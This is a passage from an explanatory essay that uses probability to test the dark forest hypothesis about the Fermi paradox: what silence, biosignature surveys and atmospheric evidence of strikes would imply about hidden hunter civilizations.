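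An empty galaxy and one where hunters keep every civilization quiet would look the same from Earth, so silence does little to distinguish them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives a 52% chance that the galaxy is empty. If we assume a 10% chance that hunters keep any others quiet, the dark forest starts with a probability of 4.8%. In the remaining cases, the chance of seeing no settlers would be about 0.4%, which is roughly what the settlement figures of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord imply. Taking the absence of settlers into account raises the probability of the dark forest to about 8% and that of the empty galaxy to about 91%. However long the silence lasts, it can't raise the dark forest to more than 1.9 times its starting probability, because silence is just as likely in an empty galaxy.

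Evidence that civilizations arise easily would raise the hypothesis's probability far more. If the chance of an empty galaxy were 5% instead of 52%, the same calculation would give the dark forest a probability of about 64%. The hypothesis would share that gain with every other explanation that applies to all civilizations, such as the zoo hypothesis. *The Great Filter* makes the related argument that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our future probably looks.

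A search for living planets is therefore a better test than another search for signals, since a galaxy full of hidden civilizations must have at least as many planets with life. If the Habitable Worlds Observatory examined 25 suitable planets and found life on none, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of such planets have detectable life. This would be almost no evidence against hidden hunters, because even 4.5 million of them would need fewer than one star in 20,000. Finding life on several planets would make civilizations more likely, but it would not show how often life produces a civilization.

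Direct evidence for hunters would have to come from a strike. The flash of an impact would be too faint and brief to catch except by luck, but astronomers already watching a planet with industrial gases in its air could see those gases disappear as dust filled the atmosphere. One such case could be an accident or a war among the inhabitants. Several cases, each soon after the planet became easy to detect, would be hard to explain without hunters. To test the berserker version, astronomers would look for a machine in our own asteroid belt.

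Evidence against Liu's version is easier to imagine. It predicts that no conspicuous civilization lasts long within reach of others, so finding two old, conspicuous ones within a hundred light-years of each other would count strongly against it. Waste heat from a whole galaxy would show that hunters had failed there or had come out of hiding. A single young transmitter would prove little, because a strike might still be on its way.
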